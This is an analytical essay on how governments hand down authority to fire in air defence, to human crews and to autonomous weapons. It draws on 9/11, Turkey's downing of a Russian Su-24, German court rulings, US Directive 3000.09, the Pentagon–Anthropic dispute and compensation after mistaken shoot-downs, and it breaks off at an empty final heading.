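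Neither figure includes attackers that a system fails to engage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army said that Patriot destroyed every Iraqi missile it engaged, but did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to engage several others. An Army inquiry concluded that the drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026 had evaded the defences, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Stricter criteria would have saved the Tornado, but elsewhere they might let through a drone like the one in Kuwait.

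There is also no count of how often an operator doubted a label and was right. These cases leave no wreckage and perhaps only a log entry. People who want a human decision need this evidence most, because it would show how many crews survived because somebody hesitated. Supporters of machine decisions lack a count of how often operators overruled a correct label and let an attacker through. Armed forces could collect some of this evidence by recording what operators and software each concluded about the same tracks and comparing both with the truth. They could do this in exercises, where they know what every aircraft was.

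Such records would also be needed for newer software, because none of the systems in the well-documented cases learned from data. A modern classifier trained on millions of radar returns might have recognised the Tornado easily, or it might confuse aircraft that no person or older program would confuse. The British board could read the Patriot's criteria and say they were too broad. With a trained network, investigators might establish that it had mislabelled a jet but still find no written rule to tighten.

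## How governments already hand down the authority to shoot

A minister who lets an air-defence battery engage aircraft by itself gives permission to shoot before anyone knows exactly what the target will be. Governments have long given human pilots and controllers the same kind of advance permission. But people can misunderstand that permission, question it or refuse to act on it, which has sometimes protected an aircraft that should not have been attacked but has also left a city undefended at times.

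### The shoot-down order of September 11, 2001

On the morning of September 11, 2001, after hijackers had flown three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the White House heard that another was approaching Washington. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney that it was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. The 9/11 Commission reports that Cheney agreed almost at once. He said he was relying on an earlier conversation with President Bush, but the Commission found no written record of it. A White House official suggested that Cheney check with the President, who confirmed the order in a call at 10:18.

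The airliner, United 93, had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back, but the Secret Service was relying on projections of its path and did not know. Cheney had therefore authorised an attack on an aircraft that was already down. His order also changed as people passed it on.

| Time | Who passed on the order | What it permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney, to a military aide | Engaging one inbound aircraft |
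| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer, to the Pentagon's command centre | Engaging inbound aircraft that the fighters could verify as hijacked |
| 10:31 | A general, to the air defence staff | Shooting down "tracks of interest" that did not respond |
| Time not recorded | Controllers, to fighters from Langley | Identifying an aircraft's type and tail number |
| From 10:42 | An Air National Guard general, to fighters from Andrews | Weapons free, with the decision left to the lead pilot |

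An airliner with a broken radio would have been safe under the 10:14 order but in danger under the 10:31 order. There is no sign that anyone intended the change.

The 10:31 message reached the Northeast Air Defense Sector, the regional headquarters controlling the Langley fighters. When an officer read it out, a controller answered that the director of operations was saying no. The sector's commander told the 9/11 Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. According to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, officials also explained that the pilots had no specific targets yet and that nobody could tell them to shoot down just any commercial plane.

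At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft. In fact, the pilots had not received the order and had not shot down any aircraft. The defense secretary is normally in the chain of command between the president and the commanders, but the order had bypassed Rumsfeld. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about the Andrews fighters, which had taken off after a Secret Service agent with a phone at each ear relayed instructions to their general. The government-authority argument depends on a connected chain from elected leaders to the weapon, but that morning one group of pilots did not receive the leaders' permission and another received it in terms the leaders had not chosen.

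The confusion may have protected people. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised an attack on what was thought to be another hijacked plane, reported 5 to 10 miles away. It turned out to be a medical helicopter. If the general's message had gone straight to a weapon programmed to fire at anything that did not respond, the helicopter's crew might have died.

But the same hesitation would have let a real attack succeed. The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if its passengers had not stopped the attack, and the sector did not receive authority to shoot until 10:31.

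### Turkey's standing order

Turkey avoided this delay by giving permission in advance. After Syrian forces shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet in June 2012, Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan changed the rules of engagement. He said Turkey would treat as a military target any "military element" that approached from the Syrian border and posed a risk (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2019). Turkish forces shot down a Syrian helicopter in 2013 and a Syrian jet in 2014.

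In autumn 2015 Russia began bombing in Syria, and its aircraft repeatedly strayed into Turkey. On October 10 Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu extended the rules from Syrian planes to everything that breached Turkish airspace, according to UNIAN's *Russian Su-24 downed upon order from ex-PM Davutoglu* (2016). On November 24 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the border.

Işık (2015) reported in *Turkey downs Russian fighter jet near Syrian border after violation of airspace* that Turkey gave the Russian bomber ten warnings before shooting it down. The incursion lasted 17 seconds, according to The Aviationist's *Turkish Air Force F-16s ambushed the Su-24 Fencer* (2015). Russia said the bomber had never left Syria, and the surviving crew member said he had heard no warning. Both men ejected, but people on the ground fired at them and killed the pilot as he came down.

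If Turkey's account is right, the incursion lasted 17 seconds, which is too short to reach a prime minister by telephone, describe the situation and get an answer. The people on duty would therefore have had to decide what to do before the bomber crossed the border. They would have had longer than 17 seconds to decide, because Turkey said its warnings went on for about five minutes.

Turkish forces may not have known whose aircraft they were shooting down. First reports described its identity as unknown, according to DW's *Turkish F-16s shoot down Russian warplane* (2015), and Erdoğan said two days later that Turkey might have warned the aircraft differently if it had known it was Russian. Davutoğlu had widened the rules because of Russian flights, so he must have foreseen that a Russian aircraft might be the target. But the rules didn't require anyone to establish an aircraft's nationality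 before firing, although the political consequences depended on that more than on anything else. A program that applied the same rules would not have checked nationality either.

Davutoğlu later said he had given the order as a general instruction, not for a specific plane, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *I ordered military to down any jet coming from Syria*. The Moscow Times' *Did Erdogan Personally Authorize Shooting Down of Russian Jet* (2019) examined a claim that Erdoğan, by then president, had authorised the attack. The claim relied on a report that quoted his earlier rules, and the newspaper could not verify that the report was authentic. Neither account describes a politician considering this particular bomber. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey detained the two F-16 pilots over alleged links to the plotters, and the mayor of Ankara blamed the movement accused of planning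 the coup for the crisis with Russia.

Putin called the shoot-down "a stab in the back" (RFE/RL, *Turkey Defends Decision To Shoot Down Russian Jet*, 2015). Russia restricted trade and tourism and moved advanced air defence missiles to Syria. No NATO country had shot down a Russian jet in more than 63 years, according to Doğru and Güçlüten's *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey* (2022), and relations recovered only about a year later.

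In its defence, Turkey said it had declared its rules in advance and explained them to Russia three times, according to a transcript from NATO (2015). This is a serious argument for advance authorisation, because an intruder who knows the rules can avoid breaking them. A government could likewise announce that an automatic battery will fire at anything that crosses a certain line. But the announcement would help only crews who know where they are, and it would commit the government to fighting over trivial violations that its ministers might prefer to ignore.

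### What a German parliament may not authorise

In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed and gave himself up. Two years later, the German parliament passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Only the defence minister or a cabinet deputy could give the order.

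Unlike Turkey's rules, this law required a senior politician to consider each aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) still declared it void. The court held that when the state kills innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground, it treats those it kills as mere objects and violates their dignity. The court rejected the arguments that people who board a plane consent to this and that they are doomed anyway.

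The court also doubted that the minister could know enough. A pilots' association had told it that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain guesswork until the end. Cabin crew added that the situation on board can change within seconds. The minister might therefore give the order too early and on uncertain facts.

The Federal Constitutional Court found, however, that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would respect their dignity, because it would hold them to the consequences of their own choices. The court was less concerned about uncertainty here, because people wrongly suspected can show that they are harmless by turning away or landing after a warning. The law was still void for such aircraft, but only because parliament lacked the power to pass it.

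The judgment concerns the use of the armed forces outside war, so it does not settle whether a battery may fire at an enemy jet in wartime. It is more useful for peacetime intrusions. A military crew that crosses a border on purpose and ignores warnings resembles the attackers in its responsibility for the danger. A crew that is lost and has a broken radio does not bear that responsibility and may be unable to show that it is harmless. A battery that fired without warning, or failed to detect that a jet had begun to turn back, would remove the chance to show harmlessness that the court relied on when it accepted the risk of error.

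The judgment also poses problems for two of the main positions on autonomous weapons. An elected parliament had authorised the shot, but the court held that no parliament could authorise killing the passengers, so an election does not make every delegation legitimate. Heyns thought that dignity requires someone to deliberate over each death. Under the German law someone would have deliberated, and the court still found a violation. The judges were not considering autonomous weapons and might well have objected to them, but their reasoning about dignity depended on who was in the aircraft, not on who decided to fire.

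German judges have also limited who may decide. In a plenary order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that when a disaster affects more than one state, the whole cabinet must decide whether to deploy the armed forces, and may not delegate the decision even in an emergency. The court then struck down the defence minister's power to act alone in urgent cases (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). Justice Reinhard Gaier, who dissented in part from the plenary order, pointed out that a cabinet is far too slow to deal with an aircraft on its way to a target. He inferred that the constitution was never meant to allow military weapons in such emergencies. The majority allowed the weapons but still required a cabinet decision, so lawful permission might not come until after the aircraft had crashed.

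Parliament has since loosened these limits where it could, in response to drones. The federal government's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) proposed letting the armed forces use weapons or jammers against uncrewed aircraft to prevent a catastrophe. For disasters within one state, where the constitution names no particular decision-maker, the bill moved the decision from the minister personally to the ministry, which can delegate it. The government said the head of the air force could receive powers over individual measures. The bill also dropped the duty to consult the interior minister first.

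The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records that parliament passed the bill unchanged on February 26, 2026. The far-right AfD voted for it alongside the governing parties, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), and the upper house let it through on March 6. The dispute is now about drones that only take pictures. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) argues that the armed forces should protect military sites from these drones and the state police should protect civilian sites.

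The new procedure also covers deployments against crewed aircraft, but the forces may still only divert these aircraft, force them to land, threaten them or fire warning shots. They may shoot at drones, and the law's usual requirement to try a warning first does not apply. German lawmakers thus let a more junior person shoot, with fewer steps beforehand, when nobody is on board. They did not specify whether that person must decide on each drone separately.

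### Drones over Poland, fighters over Estonia

NATO's responses to two Russian intrusions in September 2025 differed similarly between drones and crewed aircraft. On the night of September 9, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down at least three of them. On September 19, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland and stayed for about 12 minutes, with their transponders off and without radio contact. Italian F-35s escorted them out. Russia denied that its jets had entered Estonian airspace.

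The MiGs stayed about 40 times as long as Turkey said the Su-24 had. Under a rule like Turkey's, crossing the border could have been enough reason to fire on them, but NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, explained that allied forces had seen no immediate threat. He said commanders decide in real time whether to fire, based on what they know about an aircraft's intent, its weapons and the risk to people on the ground.

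There were probably other reasons for the difference besides the presence of pilots. Some of the drones flew deep into Poland, towards populated areas, while the MiGs kept to a strip of airspace over the sea. The Italian pilots could also fly close enough to see what the MiGs were doing and whether they carried missiles. Even so, commanders had more freedom to fire on the drones, because a mistake would not have killed a Russian crew.

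An argument followed over whether the rules were too cautious. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country would shoot down objects that clearly violated its territory but would think twice if the situation was unclear. President Trump said yes when asked whether NATO countries should shoot down Russian aircraft that entered their airspace. Germany's defence minister warned against walking into an escalation trap, and Russia's ambassador to France said shooting down a Russian plane would mean war.

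In October the press reported that allies were discussing looser and more uniform rules, because some required their pilots to confirm a threat by eye while others accepted radar data. On October 23 two Russian military aircraft crossed into Lithuania for about 18 seconds, about as long as the Su-24 had spent in Turkey. Lithuania protested, and nobody fired. When the German government proposed its drone law that December, it cited the September intrusions as evidence that military force is usually the only effective answer to military drones. It did not propose a similar change for crewed jets.

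The two intrusions also make it harder to say that a single elected government is behind each shot. Over Estonia, Italian pilots flew for an alliance whose top commander in Europe is an American general. If the pilots had fired, Estonian voters would have lived closest to the consequences, but they had not elected the Italian government.

### What a pilot can do with an order

A pilot who has permission to fire can still refuse. In September 2007 the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would order a hijacked airliner shot down if necessary, despite the court's ruling. The head of the association of German fighter crews advised pilots not to obey. German soldiers must disobey an order if carrying it out would be a crime. Jung thus learned, before any emergency, that he could not count on pilots to do what the court had forbidden.

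This power is also a burden, and a speaker quoted in Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt* still wanted a law on shoot-downs after the 2006 judgment because he thought the responsibility must not rest with the fighter pilot. If politicians leave the rules vague, the decision falls to the pilot, as it did to the pilots from Andrews.

People in the chain can also ask what an order means, as the air defence staff did in 2001, or notice that the facts do not fit it, but neither guarantees a good result. In 1983 the Soviet pilot Gennadi Osipovich intercepted a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory. He later said he had seen two rows of windows and known it was a civilian type, but he did not tell his controllers, who had not asked. He shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. In 2022 a Russian pilot fired near the British RC-135 over the Black Sea.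 According to the BBC, his wingman did not believe they had permission and swore at him, but the pilot released a second missile.

### Which of these a machine could do

Asking again is the easiest to build. A commander could add a second, lower threshold to the one Trsek proposed, so that the battery fired above the upper one, held fire below the lower one and asked an operator about anything in between. It would ask every time, whereas a person might not for fear of looking timid. The commander also has to decide what the battery does if nobody answers. In 2001 the people who were unsure did not pass on the permission to shoot, so the default was to hold fire. A battery needs an explicit instruction to hold fire when it gets no answer.

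Software could detect some discrepancies better than people. It can check an aircraft's course many times a second, and could have calculated that the Su-24 was about to leave Turkey. It could compare a track with the list of medical flights just before launch. A language model could compare successive versions of an order and flag that "verified as hijacked" had become "does not respond". But in each case someone has to supply the information and tell the program that the discrepancy matters, and Turkey's rules did not treat the bomber's imminent departure as a reason to spare it.

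It is harder to build a machine that checks whether its orders make sense. The air defence staff in 2001 hesitated partly because they knew what it would mean to shoot down an airliner full of Americans, and their training had not prepared them for such an order. An AI system might also recognise an order as unusual, but a commander would have to decide in advance how unusual an order must be before the system pauses for confirmation. An enemy who learned that threshold could try to make a genuine order look unusual enough to trigger a pause.

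Machines can refuse in a limited sense, because engineers can make a battery reject any target outside its limits. The battery would apply those limits more consistently than a crew that was frightened or bullied by a general. But a general with access to the settings could change the limits, and would then need no further cooperation. A minister who wants to use human pilots for something unlawful has to find willing ones, and they can talk to each other, resign or go to a newspaper.

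Engineers could instead let the machine refuse orders that fall within its limits but that it judges unwise. Few armed forces would accept a weapon that might do this during a raid, so in practice a machine's refusal would mostly carry out a decision that a person had made earlier. A reluctant pilot can sometimes protect people from a mistake in that decision, but the machine's refusal could not.

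### When there is no time to ask

People can also lose these powers when they have too little time to use them. Over Estonia, pilots and commanders had 12 minutes. The Turks gave warnings for about five minutes, but the bomber was over their territory for only 17 seconds. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had about one minute, and a ship's crew may have only a few seconds, too few to consult anyone. When a crew has only seconds, replacing it with a machine might seem to lose very little.

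It does change the result of doing nothing. An operator who is confused, doubtful or frozen will not fire a weapon that needs a person's command, but will let a weapon in automatic mode fire. The officers in 2001 made aircraft over Washington safer just by not passing the order on, without having to win an argument or prove the order wrong. The supervisor of an automatic battery, by contrast, has to recognise the mistake and act before the launch.

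Firing by default makes sense against incoming missiles. But a peacetime intruder like those over Estonia usually leaves enough time for a person to decide, so a government gives up little by making the battery hold fire until someone orders the shot. The choice is hardest in a mass raid by crewed aircraft, when defenders have as little time as against missiles and a wrong default could kill people on either side.

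## Whether governments answer for what autonomous weapons do

A commander who sets a battery to fire by default may cause a crew's death without ever seeing their aircraft's track. According to the government-authority argument, the commander and the elected leaders above still answer for it. This responsibility means more if officials examined the weapon beforehand and could have refused it, and if somebody loses a job, faces a court or pays the families after a mistake. It means little if a statement of regret is the only consequence. The record is fullest in the United States, though most of it concerns shots that people ordered.

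### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The president nominates all four officials, and the Senate confirms them. Emil Michael, the current under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for leaving more decisions to machines when time is short.

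The Department of Defense also requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. A weapon approved for use against drones would therefore probably need a second review before it could engage crewed fighters. The rule does not single out targets with people on board, and a change from drones to trucks might also require one.

The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons, which would usually cover the battery at the air base, remove only this senior review. Exempt weapons still need a legal review and the approvals that any new weapon needs, and officials must record why the exemption applies. A commander may not use an exempt weapon in another way without going back to the senior officials. Even so, the under secretaries need never consider the autonomous weapons most likely to fire at a crewed jet today. The deputy secretary of defense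 can also waive most of the review for an urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers approve every weapon or reject many of them. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon supervises AI more generally by surveying officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system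 once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but a government that does not monitor a weapon after fielding it will struggle to learn that the weapon mislabels aircraft.

The Pentagon has meanwhile made it harder for officials to refuse approval for counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon announcement that approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They must also explain any refusal in writing, and lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum does not change the rules for operating these weapons. The haste is understandable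 after a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. But officials who must justify only refusals have a reason to approve, and some of these weapons will be placed at airfields where friendly jets land.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the new version every year. The deadline was September 3, but no revised directive had become public by early December.

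The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A battery in automatic mode with an attentive supervisor could meet that definition. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, or tell the Pentagon to drop the senior review. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so the family of an airman killed by a badly tested weapon could not sue over a breach of the memorandum.

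Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, or by people acting on an AI system's targeting advice (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also asked whether enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing allies or civilians, so that host countries would close their bases and airspace to American forces. This is a plausible plan for an enemy who can imitate radar signals, and it would give the government a selfish reason to test carefully. Gallego wanted answers by June 26. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that, about a week after writing, he had received no reply.

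A defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is close to the government-authority argument, but the official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human had always been in the loop, which the directive does not require. When the Pentagon was preparing the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy. The 2023 version still permits operator-supervised weapons. If officials describe the policy as stricter than it is, voters cannot judge what their government has authorised.

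Voters also cannot read the Pentagon's current doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The department revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A new chapter describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

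The chapter is a forecast and authorises no weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying any, and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. Air defence has for decades used machines that start an engagement while people monitor it. Treating that arrangement as the likely future of targeting in general would be new. The government told the public nothing about this forecast until reporters obtained the text.

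### What Congress may add

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee put such provisions into its defense bill for 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement. It would also require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

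After a mistaken shoot-down, investigators could use those records to establish what the software had concluded and what it had shown the operator, instead of relying on memory. The committee also wants a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might include some of the uncounted cases in which an operator's doubt saved an aircraft.

The supervision requirement could affect an uncrewed fighter that keeps choosing targets after losing its link, because nobody could then supervise or stop it. The bill would forbid this design if a weapon must be supervised at all times, but not if it must only be capable of being supervised. Lawyers for the two sides would probably disagree about which of these the wording means.

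Liang notes two weaknesses. The directive and the bill set a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no clear definition. The Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to confirm that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would go further by extending the directive to AI that helps to plan operations or recommends engagements. This would close a gap, because the directive's review applies only to weapons, and an officer who accepts every recommendation gives a pilot little more protection than automatic mode does.

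Neither bill is law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, and staff have been negotiating a compromise. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step on December 3 that could let the defence bill pass with a stopgap spending measure. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. Jack Reed, the senator in line to lead the armed services committee, co-wrote the text on which the autonomous weapons provisions are based.

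Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new directive, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force. Self-interest gives armed forces more reason to prevent friendly fire than to spare an enemy crew that is trying to surrender.

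### A command for autonomous weapons

On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply uncrewed systems for all the services. An internal memorandum sets a deadline of January 7 for choosing a commander and a start date of October 1, 2027, for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

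According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command, but the House bill would not. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the idea will survive the negotiations. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

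A single command could make it easier to find out who bought a faulty weapon and who skipped a test, since these decisions are now spread across the services. It would not settle who answers for a particular shot, because the regional commanders would still decide when to use the weapons. The new command might blame the way a weapon was used, while the regional commander blamed the weapon itself. Seumas Miller's proposal that armed forces decide who must check a weapon and who must stop it, before anyone uses it, would be most valuable in such a dispute.

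### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic have fought over whether a supplier may limit how the government uses its product. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

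The government's best argument is that people accountable to the public should decide whether to use force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If a supplier chooses which lawful operations its product will support, part of the decision to use force passes to unelected people who might change their minds during a war. A company that maintains software may be able to alter or withdraw it after delivery, unlike the maker of an artillery shell. A weapon would also be hard to use if its suppliers set different limits. One model in an air-defence network might be allowed to target only drones, and another any aircraft as long as an operator confirmed the shot.

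Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company knew more about their failings than a customer could. Manufacturers routinely state what their products cannot safely do, and an air force that flies a jet beyond its maker's speed limit does so at its own risk. The "any lawful use" standard also gives little protection to the people most at risk from a bad classifier. The laws of war set no maximum error rate for identifying fighters and do not, in general, forbid hitting one's own side by accident, so an air-defense battery could shoot down several friendly jets and still be in lawful use.

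The government's argument is weaker on reliability, because an election gives officials the right to choose a weapon but no knowledge of how often it fails. Anthropic also said that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. That is partly a view about who should decide, where the company's argument is weaker, and better models would not necessarily change it. But a company that declines to sell something for one purpose does not control the military, since the government can buy elsewhere or build its own.

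Anthropic and the government have each won in court, but neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

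NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system on which the forces depend. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this second requirement as aimed at AI companies that want to limit government use. If the government wins this dispute completely, it will bear more responsibility, because officials who removed a supplier's limit after hearing that the product was unreliable could not later say that nobody had warned them.

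### What followed earlier shoot-downs

Nobody in the US Navy was punished after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, although the ship's crew had misread information that their own system recorded correctly. One senior commander recommended a letter of censure for the ship's anti-air warfare officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected the recommendation. The captain kept his command until the following year and later received a medal for his service in it.

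Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In February 1996, more than seven years after the attack, the two governments settled. The United States agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It did not admit legal liability.

Families who sued in American courts received nothing there. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because Congress has kept the government immune from suits over combat in wartime. It also dismissed the claims against the companies that had helped build Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system, reasoning that the immunity would lose much of its purpose if victims of combat could sue the weapons makers instead. This is the one American case that tested whether the manufacturer of such a system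 must pay for a mistaken shot, though the system had not chosen the target.

After American pilots shot down two Black Hawks in 1994, the Air Force court-martialled only one person, an officer on the radar aircraft, and the court martial acquitted him. The government paid $100,000 to the family of each foreign victim. American families could not sue because the Supreme Court has, since 1950, barred claims against the government for deaths and injuries connected with military service. Nobody appears to have faced a court martial for the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003.

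This history weakens both sides of the argument about responsibility. People who fired at the wrong aircraft have mostly gone unpunished, often for good reasons, since they were frightened, badly informed and acting within their orders. The lack of anyone to punish, which critics fear from autonomous weapons, would therefore not be entirely new. Supporters say the government will answer for its machines as it does for its people, which on this record means an investigation, sometimes a payment to foreigners, and rarely any personal consequence for a senior official who approved the equipment or the rules.

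A government can punish people and still shed responsibility by putting all of it on the person nearest the trigger. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people over the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down near Tehran in 2020, killing 176. The commander of the missile unit received the longest term. Relatives of the dead called the trial a sham that protected senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when their forces expected an American attack. With an automatic battery, the person nearest the trigger would be the officer who switched it on.

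### Germany after Kunduz

An elected government can face political consequences for a mistaken attack even when its courts give the victims very little, as happened in Germany. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. About 100 people died, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. Franz Josef Jung, the minister who had once promised to shoot down hijacked airliners, resigned from the cabinet. The country's top general and a senior defence official also lost their posts, and parliament held a long inquiry.

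They lost their posts largely because the ministry had mishandled reports of civilian deaths, and much less because of the decision to bomb. Prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein, who later became a general. The government voluntarily paid $5,000 to each affected family. When relatives sued, Germany's highest civil court held in 2016 that the law that makes the state pay for its officials' breaches of duty does not cover the armed forces' operations abroad.

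Kunduz is a fair guide to what might follow if a German battery abroad shot down the wrong aircraft, even though it was an attack on the ground and a person chose the target. The German parliament must approve armed missions abroad, so its members have a stake in what goes wrong, and they can question ministers in an inquiry. American legislators have similar powers to investigate but did not force out a defense secretary over any of the shoot-downs described above. Courts in the two countries ruled nearly the same way on the families' claims.

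### Making states pay without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the laws of war, even if nobody intended the violation. A war crime generally requires someone to have acted wilfully, so there may be no criminal when a weapon attacks civilians because of an error. Crootof thinks the victims should still have a claim. She compares this with the way companies must pay for harm from dangerous but useful activities, such as blasting, even if they were not careless.

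Governments have accepted a rule like this for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars. Despite the strict rule, the amount depended on negotiation, and Canada eventually received 3 million.

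If a battery in automatic mode destroyed an airliner, Crootof's scheme would spare the families a long argument about whether the programmer, the commander or the minister was to blame. It would do less for military crews. An enemy fighter is normally a lawful target, so destroying it creates no claim. Shooting down a friendly jet does not usually violate the laws of war either, so the relatives of the two British airmen would probably get nothing under the 2016 proposal. To cover friendly crews, a government would have to change its own law on claims by service members, and allies would have to agree to pay compensation for killing one another's crews.

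Paying compensation might not make governments more careful. At the rate the United States paid for wage earners on Flight 655, compensation for the two crew of a fighter shot down by mistake would be $600,000, while a single modern Patriot interceptor costs several million. Losing the jet would cost a defence ministry far more than the compensation. The money helps the families, and a duty to pay automatically would at least record each mistake in the public accounts. But changing how governments choose and test these weapons requires pressure on the officials responsible, through Congress, the courts or their careers.

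### How much an operator's approval changes

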